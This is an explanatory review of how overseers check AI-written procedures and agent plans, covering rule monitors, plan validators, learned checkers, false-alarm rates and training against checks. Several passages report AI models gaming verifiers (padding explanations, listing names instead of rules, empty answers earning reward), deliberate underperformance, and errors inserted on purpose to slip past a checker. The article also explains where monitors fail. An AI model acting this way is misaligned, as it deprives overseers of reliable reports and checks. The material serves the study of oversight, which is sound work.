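SOTERIA had no violations in any of the 207 tasks, with any of the four models tested. The monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so the result shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the formulas capture the company's policies. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added others that were missing. An overseer who writes the rules for a new domain should expect to do the same.

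#### Costs and blocked work

Writing and checking the rules took a few hours for each of the three domains. With Claude Opus 4.6, SOTERIA raised the cost of an airline task from 32 to 80 cents, because the model has to write a new plan whenever the customer replies. On a set of file and document tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from 97 to 43 cents.

He and colleagues don't report how often SOTERIA blocks a sound plan, but the number of tasks completed gives some indication, since agents should finish fewer tasks if the rules often block useful work. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90% of retail tasks with SOTERIA, up from 54% without it, even counting tasks where it broke a rule without SOTERIA. Without a plan, the agent often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

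Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 file and document tasks without SOTERIA and eight with it. It followed every rule in only five of the 13. One rule for these tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, so an agent could produce the right file and still break the rule. A company that wants every file checked would not consider blocking such a run a false alarm, but someone who only wants the file probably would.

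A completed task can also hide an important violation. In one airline task, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, apparently because business-class tickets can be cancelled, and then cancelled it. It never checked whether the passenger had flown. The benchmark gave it full marks because the reservation ended up cancelled.

The benefit of planning over monitoring alone is less certain. SOTERIA completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, in five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries per plan. AgentSpec, which monitors calls against similar rules but has no verified plan, completed 48.0%, and the margins of error overlapped. AgentSpec let through about four violations per run, so SOTERIA's advantage was clearer in enforcing the rules than in completing tasks.

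## Do the checks still work as procedures get longer?

Most of the procedures in these experiments are short. BioPRM's protocols have at most seven steps, and the median procedure in StepBench has four. But an overseer might have to judge a protocol with 50 steps, or a robot's plan for a whole day.

As procedures get longer, a check could take too long, flag too many sound procedures or miss more errors. A plan validator with correct inputs gives the right verdict at any length, so computing time is the main concern. For a learned checker, false alarms and missed errors matter more.

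### Computing time

A validator can store the state so that checking or changing a fact takes about the same time however many facts there are. In a fixed sequence, a simple step with three preconditions and two effects therefore takes about five operations, and 1,000 such steps take about 5,000, so the work grows in proportion to the number of steps.

SAGE's gate took 0.008 milliseconds per plan, so checking a plan a thousand times as long should take about 8 milliseconds.

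Steps that overlap in time require more tests. The validator by Abdulaziz and Koller tests the conditions of every ongoing step between each pair of successive events. It runs 100 tests for 100 steps that happen one after another. If all 100 are under way at once, each step spans an average of 100 gaps between events, which brings the total to 10,000 tests.

A learned checker can have a similar problem. Suppose a language model judges one step at a time and rereads everything up to that step. It reads 55 steps' worth of text to check a 10-step procedure and 5,050 steps' worth to check a 100-step one. Saving some of the model's work between steps would reduce the repeated computation.

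Other features can make checking much harder. The table gives worst-case results from *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation* (Nebel and Bäckström, 1994) and *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015). The second paper also cites the results for branches.

| Procedure | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of simple steps | Is it valid? | Polynomial |
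| Flexible order, each step always has the same effects | Does every order work? | Polynomial |
| Flexible order, each step always has the same effects | Does any order work? | NP-complete |
| Flexible order, effects depend on the state | Does every order work? | co-NP-complete |
| Large tasks divided into smaller ones | Do the steps follow from an allowed division? | NP-complete |
| Branches but no loops | Is it valid? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
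| Branches and loops | Is it valid? | EXPSPACE-complete |

The time needed to solve a polynomial problem grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For NP-complete and co-NP-complete problems, every known general method can take exponentially long. Checking plans with branches is at least as hard, and checking plans with loops may also need exponentially more memory. These are worst cases, and many real procedures would be much easier to check.

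**Flexible order.** Ten steps that can come in any order allow 3,628,800 different sequences. Nebel and Bäckström proved that a program needn't try them all if each step always has the same effects. For each precondition of each step, it only has to check that:

1. The fact holds at the start, or a step that must come earlier makes it true.
2. No step that could come either before or after makes it false.
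3. If a step that must come earlier makes it false, another step makes it true again in between.

If every precondition passes, every order works.

The shortcut fails when an action's effects depend on the current state. In one of Nebel and Bäckström's examples, charging a robot fills an almost empty battery but damages a full one. The program then has to account for what might have happened before the robot charges.

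Finding out whether at least one order works is also hard, even with simple effects. Checking whether every order works is easier, and this is usually what an overseer cares about, because instructions that let the reader choose the order should work in any order.

Twenty yes-or-no decisions in a row create 1,048,576 routes through a procedure. Some routes may share states, which saves work, but a checker can't always rely on this.

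In PDDL 2.1, checking procedures with continuously changing quantities, such as temperature, stays manageable if those quantities follow linear or quadratic functions and don't affect one another. There is no general method for arbitrary equations.

Some planners start with a large task, such as "make breakfast", and use rules to divide it into smaller ones. A validator must then check both that the steps are executable and that they come from a division the rules allow. Suppose breakfast is tea and porridge, and the plan mixes the steps for both. If "boil water" appears twice, the validator has to work out which boiling belongs to which dish. The number of possible assignments grows very quickly as more steps are repeated.

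Behnke and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even when the order is fixed and every step is executable. It can be solved in polynomial time if the rules fix the order of all the smaller tasks, because the check is then like parsing a sentence with a grammar. Lauer, Lin and Bercher, in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, identify other restrictions that make the problem easier. An overseer could also require the planner to supply the full division, with each step assigned to its task, which a program can check quickly.

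### False alarms add up

Suppose a checker flags each sound step with probability *f*. It passes a sound step with probability 1 − *f*. If its verdicts on different steps are independent, it passes all *n* steps with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that it raises at least one flag on a sound procedure is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table applies the formula to the rates for BioPRM and Claude Sonnet 5 in the protocol test, and to a much lower one.

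| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1.61% (BioPRM) | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 10.6% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

A rate that looks excellent for single steps can therefore make a checker nearly useless for telling good long procedures from bad ones. But these figures are extrapolations, because the test included no protocols this long, and the verdicts may not be independent.

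In practice, false alarms often cluster. A checker that misinterprets one term may flag every step that uses it. Suppose a checker with BioPRM's false-alarm rate judges 1,000 sound procedures of 50 steps each. It will raise about 805 false alarms. These will affect about 556 procedures if they are independent, but only about 80 if they come ten to a procedure. Clustered false alarms are also quicker to clear, since one explanation may resolve all ten.

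One remedy is a stricter threshold for raising a flag, though the checker would then miss more real errors. To keep the false-alarm rate at 10% for 100-step procedures, it could flag only about 0.1% of sound steps, a fifteenth of BioPRM's rate.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gives some idea of the trade-off between catching errors and raising false alarms when language models check chains of reasoning. One prompt caught 79% of omissions and flagged 20% of the sound chains. Another, which targeted omissions, caught 90% but flagged 50% of the sound chains. A generic prompt also flagged 20% of the sound chains but caught only 31% of omissions, so improving the prompt may help more than changing the threshold for flagging a chain.

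Another remedy is to give the whole procedure a single score, as BioPRM also does, so that the chance of a false alarm doesn't automatically grow with each step. BioPRM's whole-protocol score flagged 9.4% of sound protocols, while the formula gives about 7% for a protocol of 4.4 steps, the average length in that test. The single score therefore didn't obviously help with short protocols, but it might with long ones.

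Whole-procedure verdicts do not always raise fewer false alarms than checks of smaller parts. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared them with GoV, a method that checks blocks of reasoning in order, on 400 solutions to school mathematics problems. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the single verdict flagged 1.6% of sound solutions and GoV flagged 5.2%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the single verdict flagged 20.7% and GoV flagged 4.7%. The single-verdict results came from a public leaderboard, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

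### Errors that a checker misses

In a recipe, the cook might set aside half the butter at step 3 and use it at step 40. To check step 40, a language model has to find the earlier instruction and make sure nothing in between used up the butter, whereas a plan validator only has to look up whether the butter is still there.

Researchers rarely report how coverage changes with length. The closest result comes from the same study of reasoning errors, which used an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. Half the solutions contained an inserted error, and Llama 3.3 70B had to find the first error. The table gives its scores with GoV and with PRO, the study's own method.

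| Problem size | GoV | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| 6 | 72.3% | 79.8% |
| 8 | 46.6% | 56.5% |

Both methods got much worse as the chains of calculation grew. However, these scores don't measure coverage, because a checker can lose points for flagging the wrong step even though the flag would still warn an overseer that something is wrong. The decline may not apply to ordinary instructions either, since in StepBench, Gemini 3 Flash found the faulty step more often in longer procedures.

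PRO tries to deal with errors that come to light only later, as when the car on its way to Madrid runs short of fuel because the driver didn't refuel in Berlin. GoV checks each block against what came before, so it may blame the last leg. PRO works as follows:

1. It checks whether each block follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next.
2. If a block passes the first test but fails the second, PRO splits the two blocks into smaller steps and checks again.
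3. It lists blocks that might have caused the problem, rewrites each one, and tests whether the conflict disappears.
4. It uses the results to choose the most likely source.

On chains of medical reasoning, PRO with Qwen2.5-32B located 40% of the first errors, compared with 28% for GoV. But it also flagged 29% of the sound chains, compared with 18% for GoV, so at least some of the improvement may come from flagging errors more readily.

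#### Errors after the first

A long procedure can contain several errors, but many tests give no credit for finding more than one. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of learned checkers, allows any verdict on steps after the first faulty one. This makes sense for a proof, where later steps may depend on the mistake. But a checker could get a perfect score by this standard without ever finding a second error.

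A plan validator that stops at the first unmet precondition has the same limitation. If a 100-step procedure has five unrelated errors, the reviewer may need five rounds of repair and checking to find them all.

A learned checker that judges every step is more likely to notice that something is wrong when a procedure contains several errors. Suppose it has a 70% chance of catching each error, independently of the others. In procedures with three errors, it will flag at least one 97% of the time, but it will find all three only 34% of the time. An overseer who fixes the flagged steps and then trusts the result will often leave an error behind.

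### Length or unfamiliar wording?

Long procedures may also contain more unfamiliar terms, so a drop in performance could have more than one cause. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced some or all of the names of actions and facts in 40 block-stacking problems with meaningless ones, to separate the effect of unfamiliar terms from that of length. They changed nothing else, so the shortest valid plan for each problem stayed the same length.

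| Names replaced | Valid plans by Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more plans with malformed or impossible actions. As with the Mystery puzzles, the renaming would not affect a validator.

The experiment suggests that a short procedure in unfamiliar language can be harder for a model than a longer one in familiar language. But it was small, used an older model, and tested plan writing. A model that checks plans might behave differently. When Debnath and colleagues tested the same model on different problems, it solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with meaningless ones. They have no explanation for this.

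The researchers also tested how well a program can predict the length of the shortest plan without finding one. The best method was a decades-old formula that assumes steps never make a fact false. It calculates how soon each unmet goal could then become true and adds up the results. Its ranking of problems had a correlation of 0.93 with the true plan lengths, compared with 0.66 for counting objects. An overseer could use such an estimate to decide which problems need a stronger planner, but only if formal rules exist. The researchers left out problems that their search couldn't solve within 12 steps, so the result may not hold for long plans.

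### Repairing only the part that failed

If a language model loses track of the state, a program can keep the record instead. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combined this with automatic repairs for household robots. Their system keeps a graph of where things are, what is open and what the robot is holding. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan.
2. A program simulates the plan and stops at the first broken rule.
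3. If the rule implies a repair, the program makes it. For example, if the robot is too far away to pick up a cup, the program adds a step for going to the cup.
4. The program simulates the repaired plan and continues in this way until the plan passes or it has no more repairs to offer.
5. It sends any remaining problem back to the language model, which can write up to five plans in total.

Repairing an error and continuing exposes later errors that a single run would miss. It also means the model doesn't have to rewrite a whole plan because one step is missing.

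The researchers tested 100 single tasks that took about 12 actions each, and 500 instructions that combined two to five tasks and took about 19 actions each. The table gives the success rates with the small model Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Single tasks | Combined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model's plan without checks | 41.2% | 19.9% |
| Errors sent back to the model | 76.4% | 75.6% |
| Program's repairs only | 76.2% | not reported |
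| GAVEL | 91.8% | 92.6% |

Without checks, the success rate was about half as high on the longer instructions, while with GAVEL it didn't fall. This isn't a clean test of length, though, because the two sets contain different tasks, and each task in a combined instruction was shorter than those in the first set.

For the even smaller Qwen3-4B, the program's repairs worked better than sending errors back to the model. Repairs raised success on single tasks from 21.8% to 67.7% with one model call, while feedback raised it to 55.4% and took an average of 3.4 calls.

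GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 of the combined instructions, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 24.6% to 99.2% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 38.6% to 99.4%, with almost no extra planning time. The scores without GAVEL are surprisingly low for such capable models, which may be partly because the rules are strict. A plan fails if it leaves a container open or a dangerous appliance on.

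The researchers scored the plans in a simple simulator whose action rules are much the same as GAVEL's, which favours their system. They also ran the single tasks in a full simulator, which took about 17 minutes per plan instead of one second, and the results agreed every time. But the tests assume that the robot can carry out each allowed action, so they don't show whether its arm could reach the cup.

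Of GAVEL's 38 remaining failures on the combined tasks, 21 came from misidentifying the objects in the instruction. Only five were plans that couldn't be executed.

### Checking in modules

GAVEL also divides the work, checking and repairing the plan for each task separately before joining the plans and simulating the whole sequence. The simulation is needed because plans that work separately can interfere with each other. For example, a plan that begins by picking up a plate will fail if the previous plan left the robot holding a cup. If the joined plan fails, GAVEL tries the tasks in a different order. Dividing the work is easier here than it would be for most protocols, because the researchers chose tasks that didn't depend on each other.

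When later parts do depend on earlier ones, each module needs a contract, like those for SOTERIA's ready-made sub-plans. A module for making tea might require a full kettle and guarantee a cup of tea and an empty kettle. A checker can test each module against its own contract and then test whether each contract guarantees what the next one requires.

Splitting a procedure into modules reduces the reading for a language model that rereads earlier steps. Ten modules of ten steps require it to read 550 steps, counting repeats, and to check the contracts. One procedure of 100 steps requires it to read 5,050.

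Dividing a procedure into modules reduces how much a reviewer has to read after a false alarm, but not the chance of one. At BioPRM's rate, a sound 100-step procedure has an 80% chance of at least one flag, whether or not it is divided. Each ten-step module has a 15% chance, so the checker flags 1.5 of the ten modules on average, and a reviewer would have about 15 steps to read instead of 100.

Checking modules separately is weakest when a contract leaves out a relevant fact. If the tea module's contract omits the fact that the kettle ends up empty, the next module may be written for a full kettle. Each module will then pass its own check, but the combined procedure will fail. A plan validator can catch this by simulating the whole procedure again, which takes very little compute. A learned checker would have to reread the whole procedure, which brings back all the problems of checking a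 long text.

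## What can an overseer conclude from a pass or a flag, and does the signal survive training?

Coverage and the false-alarm rate are measured on procedures already known to be wrong or sound. An overseer who sees a flag or a pass wants to know how likely the procedure is to be wrong, and that also depends on how common errors are.

### From error rates to the chance of an error

Suppose a share *p* of all procedures are wrong, and a checker has coverage *c* and false-alarm rate *f*. Then a share *pc* are both wrong and flagged, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are sound but flagged anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged procedure is wrong is

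*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

and the chance that a passed procedure is wrong is

*p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

*BioPRM*, the checker trained on biological protocols, had 79.60% coverage and a 9.37% false-alarm rate. If 100 of 1,000 protocols are wrong, it will flag about 80 of them, along with 84 of the 900 sound ones, so 49% of its flags are correct. Of the 836 protocols it passes, 20 (2.4%) are wrong.

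The table compares it with GPT-6 Luna, which caught 75% of the faulty protocols in the same test but also flagged 43% of the sound ones.

| Protocols that are wrong | BioPRM: correct flags | BioPRM: wrong passes | Luna: correct flags | Luna: wrong passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 64% | 30% |
| 10% | 49% | 2.4% | 16% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.2% | 2% | 0.4% |

BioPRM's flags look so reliable on the test set because about half of the protocols in it were wrong. At an error rate of 1%, 92% of the same checker's flags are mistaken, because there are far more sound protocols for it to flag by mistake. The low share of wrong passes in the bottom row also reflects the low error rate, since an overseer who passed everything without checking would be wrong only 1% of the time.

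When errors are rare, it may be worth catching fewer of them to reduce false alarms. Another checker in the test, which judged only whole protocols, caught 71% of the faulty ones and flagged 5.4% of the sound ones. At an error rate of 10%, 59% of its flags would be correct. For every 1,000 protocols, an overseer would have 44 fewer to read than with BioPRM but would miss nine more faulty ones. A stricter threshold for flagging could probably give BioPRM a similar balance, since its designers chose the current one on a set in which 47% of the protocols were wrong.

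In practice, the overseer doesn't know *p*. Samani and Atkeson recommend checking a random sample of a model's output even after it has done well, because a system that examines only some of the output can't detect whether the rest has got worse. Suppose an overseer reads all 164 flagged protocols and finds 80 wrong, then reads a random 84 of the 836 that passed and finds two wrong. Each protocol in the sample represents about ten, so the estimated total is 80 + 20 = 100 wrong protocols. This estimate is rough, since if 20 of the passed protocols were wrong, a sample of 84 would include none of them about 12% of the time.

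### What the flags cost in review time

Chang and colleagues paid their annotators an average of $28 an hour, and each reading of a procedure cost $6, so a reading took about 13 minutes. The next table assumes that every review takes this long and that the reader catches every error. Both assumptions are optimistic for laboratory protocols, which need a specialist reader.

| What a person reads, out of 1,000 | Hours if 10% are wrong | Time per error found | Hours if 1% are wrong | Time per error found |
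|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 217 | 2.2 hours | 217 | 22 hours |
| BioPRM's flags | 36 | 27 minutes | 22 | 2.7 hours |
| GPT-6 Luna's flags | 100 | 1.3 hours | 93 | 12 hours |

Flags can be useful even when most of them are wrong. If 1% of protocols contain errors, only 8% of BioPRM's flags are correct, but an overseer who reads the flagged protocols finds errors eight times as fast as one who reads protocols at random.

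Whether a procedure is worth reading depends on what an error would cost. Reading pays if

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of reading

Suppose 10% of procedures are wrong and each reading costs $6. A procedure flagged by BioPRM is then worth reading if an error would cost more than about $12 (two readings), and a passed one is worth reading if an error would cost more than $246 (41 readings). The check changes the overseer's decision only between those amounts. Below $12, even flagged procedures aren't worth reading, and above $246, the overseer should read everything, so the check saves no work. For GPT-6 Luna, the range is narrower, from $37 to $131.

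An error that ruins a month of laboratory work is far above either range. A pass from one of these checkers would not justify skipping the review.

### Which decisions the signal suits

A plan validator with correct inputs never flags a sound plan, so automatically rejecting the plans it flags is safe however rare errors are. If 10% of protocols were faulty, automatically rejecting those flagged by BioPRM would discard 84 sound protocols for every 80 faulty ones. That might be acceptable if a model can write a replacement in seconds, but not if each protocol took a scientist a week to write.

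An overseer can use error scores to decide which procedures people should review first, as long as faulty procedures usually score higher than sound ones. In BioPRM's test, a randomly chosen faulty protocol got a higher error score than a randomly chosen sound one in 91.5% of cases. Unlike the share of flags that are correct, this figure doesn't depend on how common errors are. An overseer with ten hours for review could read the 46 protocols with the highest error scores.

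**Locating a fault.** VAL reports the step that fails, though the mistake may be in an earlier step. In a test where 11% of all steps were wrong, 85% of the steps BioPRM flagged were wrong. People disagreed so often about where everyday instructions first failed that a judge's answer only suggests where to start reading.

**Comparing models.** Mistakes about single procedures matter less in an average over thousands. If a checker flags a share *r* of a model's procedures, the share that are really wrong is about

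(*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

With BioPRM's rates, a model with 30% of its protocols flagged gets about 29% of all its protocols wrong, and a model with 16.4% flagged gets 10% wrong. This comparison works only if the checker's rates are the same for both models, which may not be true if one of them was trained against the checker.

### Consistent procedures with a bad purpose

A pass is evidence against a fault only if procedures with that fault pass less often than others. Instructions for stealing a car can be just as consistent as instructions for servicing one. If one procedure in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and harmful procedures pass as often as harmless ones, the chance that a passed procedure is harmful is still one in 1,000.

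An internally consistent procedure also passes when its goal isn't what the user wanted, as with the tea instructions for someone who had asked for coffee. An agent's plan to delete photographs it should have archived would pass too, unless someone other than the model had specified that the photographs must still exist at the end.

Deliberately weak work is harder to rule out, because it needn't break any rule or miss the stated goal. A model could write a protocol that runs without error but finds nothing, because it tests three samples when thirty are needed to detect the effect. In a formal domain, an overseer could at least compare the length of a plan with one from a conventional planner, but most written procedures have no such baseline.

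A model might also insert errors on purpose. The published coverage figures may not apply to such errors, because researchers measured them on errors that nobody was trying to hide from the checker. BioPRM was weakest on unmet preconditions, so a saboteur who knew this would favour those errors. If the checker flagged some type of sabotage only 9.37% of the time, the same rate as for sound protocols, neither a flag nor a pass would be evidence of whether a protocol contained that sabotage.

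### The case for hard validators

A 2.4% rate of wrong passes may still be too high. Samani and Atkeson argue that when even rare errors matter, estimating a model's reliability is not enough to prevent them. They say prevention requires an independently verified mechanism that works however often the model is wrong.

In the block-stacking experiment, only 40 of GPT-4's first 100 plans were valid. When VAL checked the plans and sent back the errors, 88 ended up valid, and VAL would have stopped a robot from executing the other 12. When GPT-4 judged the plans instead, the robot would have executed 38 invalid ones.

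Samani and Atkeson describe three places for such a mechanism. A validator approves or rejects a whole plan before anyone uses it. A filter changes individual actions as the robot carries them out, for example by limiting how far an arm can move. A monitor watches the robot and must hand control to a backup system early enough for the backup to prevent an accident.

A filter can block only the violations that its model predicts, so the model has to cover everything the system can do. Similarly, a validator can reject only the violations that its rules cover, so before relying on a pass, an overseer should find the rule that enforces each critical requirement. If a requirement has no such rule, a pass is no evidence that the procedure meets it.

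Many requirements have no hard validator, but designers can instead limit how often the system acts on a mistake. In KnowNo, a robot planner that Samani and Atkeson describe, a language model scores several possible next actions. The designers set a cut-off using instructions whose right actions they already know, so that the actions above it include the right one with, say, 95% probability. If only one action is above the cut-off, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user. This limits the overall risk without verifying any single action, but only for instructions similar to those used to set the cut-off.

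### Training a model with VAL as the reward

Besides judging finished procedures, the checker can help produce better ones through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. But the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task properly, which would weaken the check as an oversight signal.

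Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, used VAL to score plans by a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. The model had first spent one pass through the training data copying plans from a conventional planner, after which 51.9% of its own plans were valid. It then wrote three plans for each problem and received these rewards:

| VAL's finding | Reward |
|---|---|
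| Valid plan | +1.0 |
| Readable plan that misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Unmet precondition | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

Oddly, these rewards score an unreadable plan above a readable one with an impossible step, but the much larger reward for a valid plan seems to have outweighed this. After half a pass through the data, 80.1% of the model's plans for new problems in the ten training domains were valid. Copying alone took two passes to reach 75.2% and three to reach 82.9%. Training with VAL wasn't faster overall, because each pass took about five times as long.

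Compared with three passes of copying in the same compact notation, training with VAL raised the share of valid plans from 4% to 92% in block stacking but lowered it from 62% to 14% in a parking domain.

Belcamino and colleagues then tested the model on 500 problems from two domains it had never seen. Neither it nor the versions trained only by copying solved any of them. The model's plans were readable and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. A check on preconditions alone would probably have passed most of these plans.

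VAL thus remained a trustworthy measure after training, but the skill learned with its help didn't carry over to unfamiliar domains. The experiment tested only one very small model on two such domains, so larger models might do better.

### Training a model with a learned judge

Chang and colleagues did the equivalent for everyday instructions. They trained three models on 100,000 procedures from the web, using their judge's verdicts as part of the reward. Two other models then scored the results, because a gain that appeared only in the training judge's scores would be suspicious.

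| Trained model | Gain according to How2Judge | According to GPT-5 | According to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.2 points | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.1 points | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10.6 points | 11.1 | 6.8 |

The average gain was 11.3 points with the training judge and 8.0 with Gemini, or about 70% as large. Gemini is the better test because How2Judge learned from GPT-5's verdicts. The models' average performance on 12 unrelated benchmarks hardly changed.

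But these runs also rewarded the models for staying close to the length of a reference procedure. A procedure within 20% of that length got the full reward for length. Beyond 20%, the reward fell quickly, to 0.13 out of 1 for a procedure 53% too long.

In preliminary runs without this control, the answers grew and the scores rose with them:

| Model | Score before training | With length control | Without length control | Length without control |
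|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 | 43.5 | 54.4 | 1.34 times the reference |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 1.53 times the reference |

Without the control, the 8-billion-parameter model scored almost the same as GPT-5, which got 68.0. An overseer who looked only at the scores might have concluded that a small open model now wrote instructions as well as GPT-5.

Chang and colleagues could correct for the judge's bias towards longer answers because they already knew about it, but an unnoticed bias would have gone into the reward.

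### How models exploit a partial check

Researchers disagree about how much damage a flawed check does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which reinforcement learning works despite a checker's mistakes and any exploitation comes from habits the model already had, and another in which training makes the exploitation worse.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of the second account. Models saw descriptions of trains and had to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the answer gave the right direction for each train. GPT-5-mini sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed even though it wasn't a rule. It did this more often when it had more time to reason, 84 times at the highest setting and never at the lowest.

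Renaming the trains exposed the trick, because a real rule, unlike a list, still works with new names. Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of another model, one with the original check and one with the renaming check. Only the copy trained with the original check increasingly learned to pass without finding rules.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of flaw in the checks used for training. The models explained why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request by naming the facts that decided it. The set of possible requests was small enough for a program to work out exactly which facts mattered, so the researchers could track the true quality of the explanations while training with a flawed check. The average true score was 0.731 before training.

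| Check used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Rules with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Only whether the named facts are sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

The last check doesn't penalize naming too many facts, so the models learned to pad their explanations, citing eight facts, for example, when three decided the outcome. In the first of these runs, the score on the flawed check was 0.940, while the true score fell to 0.667. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, padding did much less harm, though it still did some in all ten runs. They couldn't explain the difference.

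A precondition check has a similar gap, because it doesn't penalise harmless extra steps. The result for a missing rule is more encouraging. The incomplete rules in this experiment still ranked most explanations correctly, which matters because no set of rules for everyday procedures is likely to be complete. A missing rule about a 30-day wait would be different if leaving out the wait made a procedure shorter and the model therefore more likely to produce it.

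Another weakness of checking each step for errors is that a text with no content has none. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained models on mathematics problems with two learned step-checkers. The models got high rewards with accuracy below 4%, in one case by writing only a sentence promising to solve the problem.

Training against a weak check doesn't always go this badly. Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) trained small models to write Python programs, using either about three tests per task or about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. About half of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests really had bugs, and in the other cases the stricter tests were at fault. But on new tasks the two groups of models finished within 0.2 points of each other. The untrained models already wrote the same faulty programs,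 and these didn't become more common over 400 training steps, so the models don't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), training with a language model's verdicts on a checklist of requirements improved instruction-following by up to 11.1 points, as measured by fixed rules. But when a model judged its own answers, its verdicts became too lenient unless the researchers took steps to prevent it.

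### Should the check stay out of training?

If developers never train against a check, the model has less opportunity to learn the check's weaknesses, but they also give up an inexpensive way to improve the procedures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 procedures are wrong and a checker with BioPRM's rates catches 80 of them. Training then eliminates 60 of those 80 detectable errors. All 60 of the affected procedures might now be sound, or 20 of them might still be wrong in ways that the checker misses.

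| | Before training | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong procedures | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged procedures | 164 | 110 | 108 |
| Passes that are wrong | 2.4% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

Even in the good case, a pass is hardly more reliable than before, because training removed the errors that the checker would have caught. In the bad case, there are fewer errors overall, but a pass is nearly twice as likely to be wrong. The number of flags is almost the same in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from the check which has happened.

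The reward record may not help either. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to produce 12 digits, but the check covered only the last two. A correct answer and a shortcut therefore earned the same reward, and only a separate test of correctness could tell them apart.

Training on the signal is easiest to justify when the validator is exact and people wrote the goal. A model can't get a high reward from VAL without writing valid plans, so the main risk is that the rules or the goal leave something out. With a learned judge, the gains in Chang and colleagues' experiment seem too large to give up, but the overseer then needs other evidence about the procedures. The best source is probably people reading a random sample of those that passed. A second judge can check more procedures, provided it doesn't miss the same errors as the first.

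Developers can also look for weaknesses in a checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes attacking a checker with deliberately awkward inputs. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest giving it pairs of answers whose true quality is known and counting how often it ranks the worse one higher. Their check for sufficient facts made this mistake in 21% of pairs, and their check of the decision alone did no better than guessing. For procedures, one pair could be a sound recipe and a copy with a step missing, and another could be a concise recipe and a padded one.

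A check can lose its independence even when it isn't part of the training reward. If developers run it after every training attempt and keep the model that passes most often, they are selecting for passes, including those caused by the check's mistakes.
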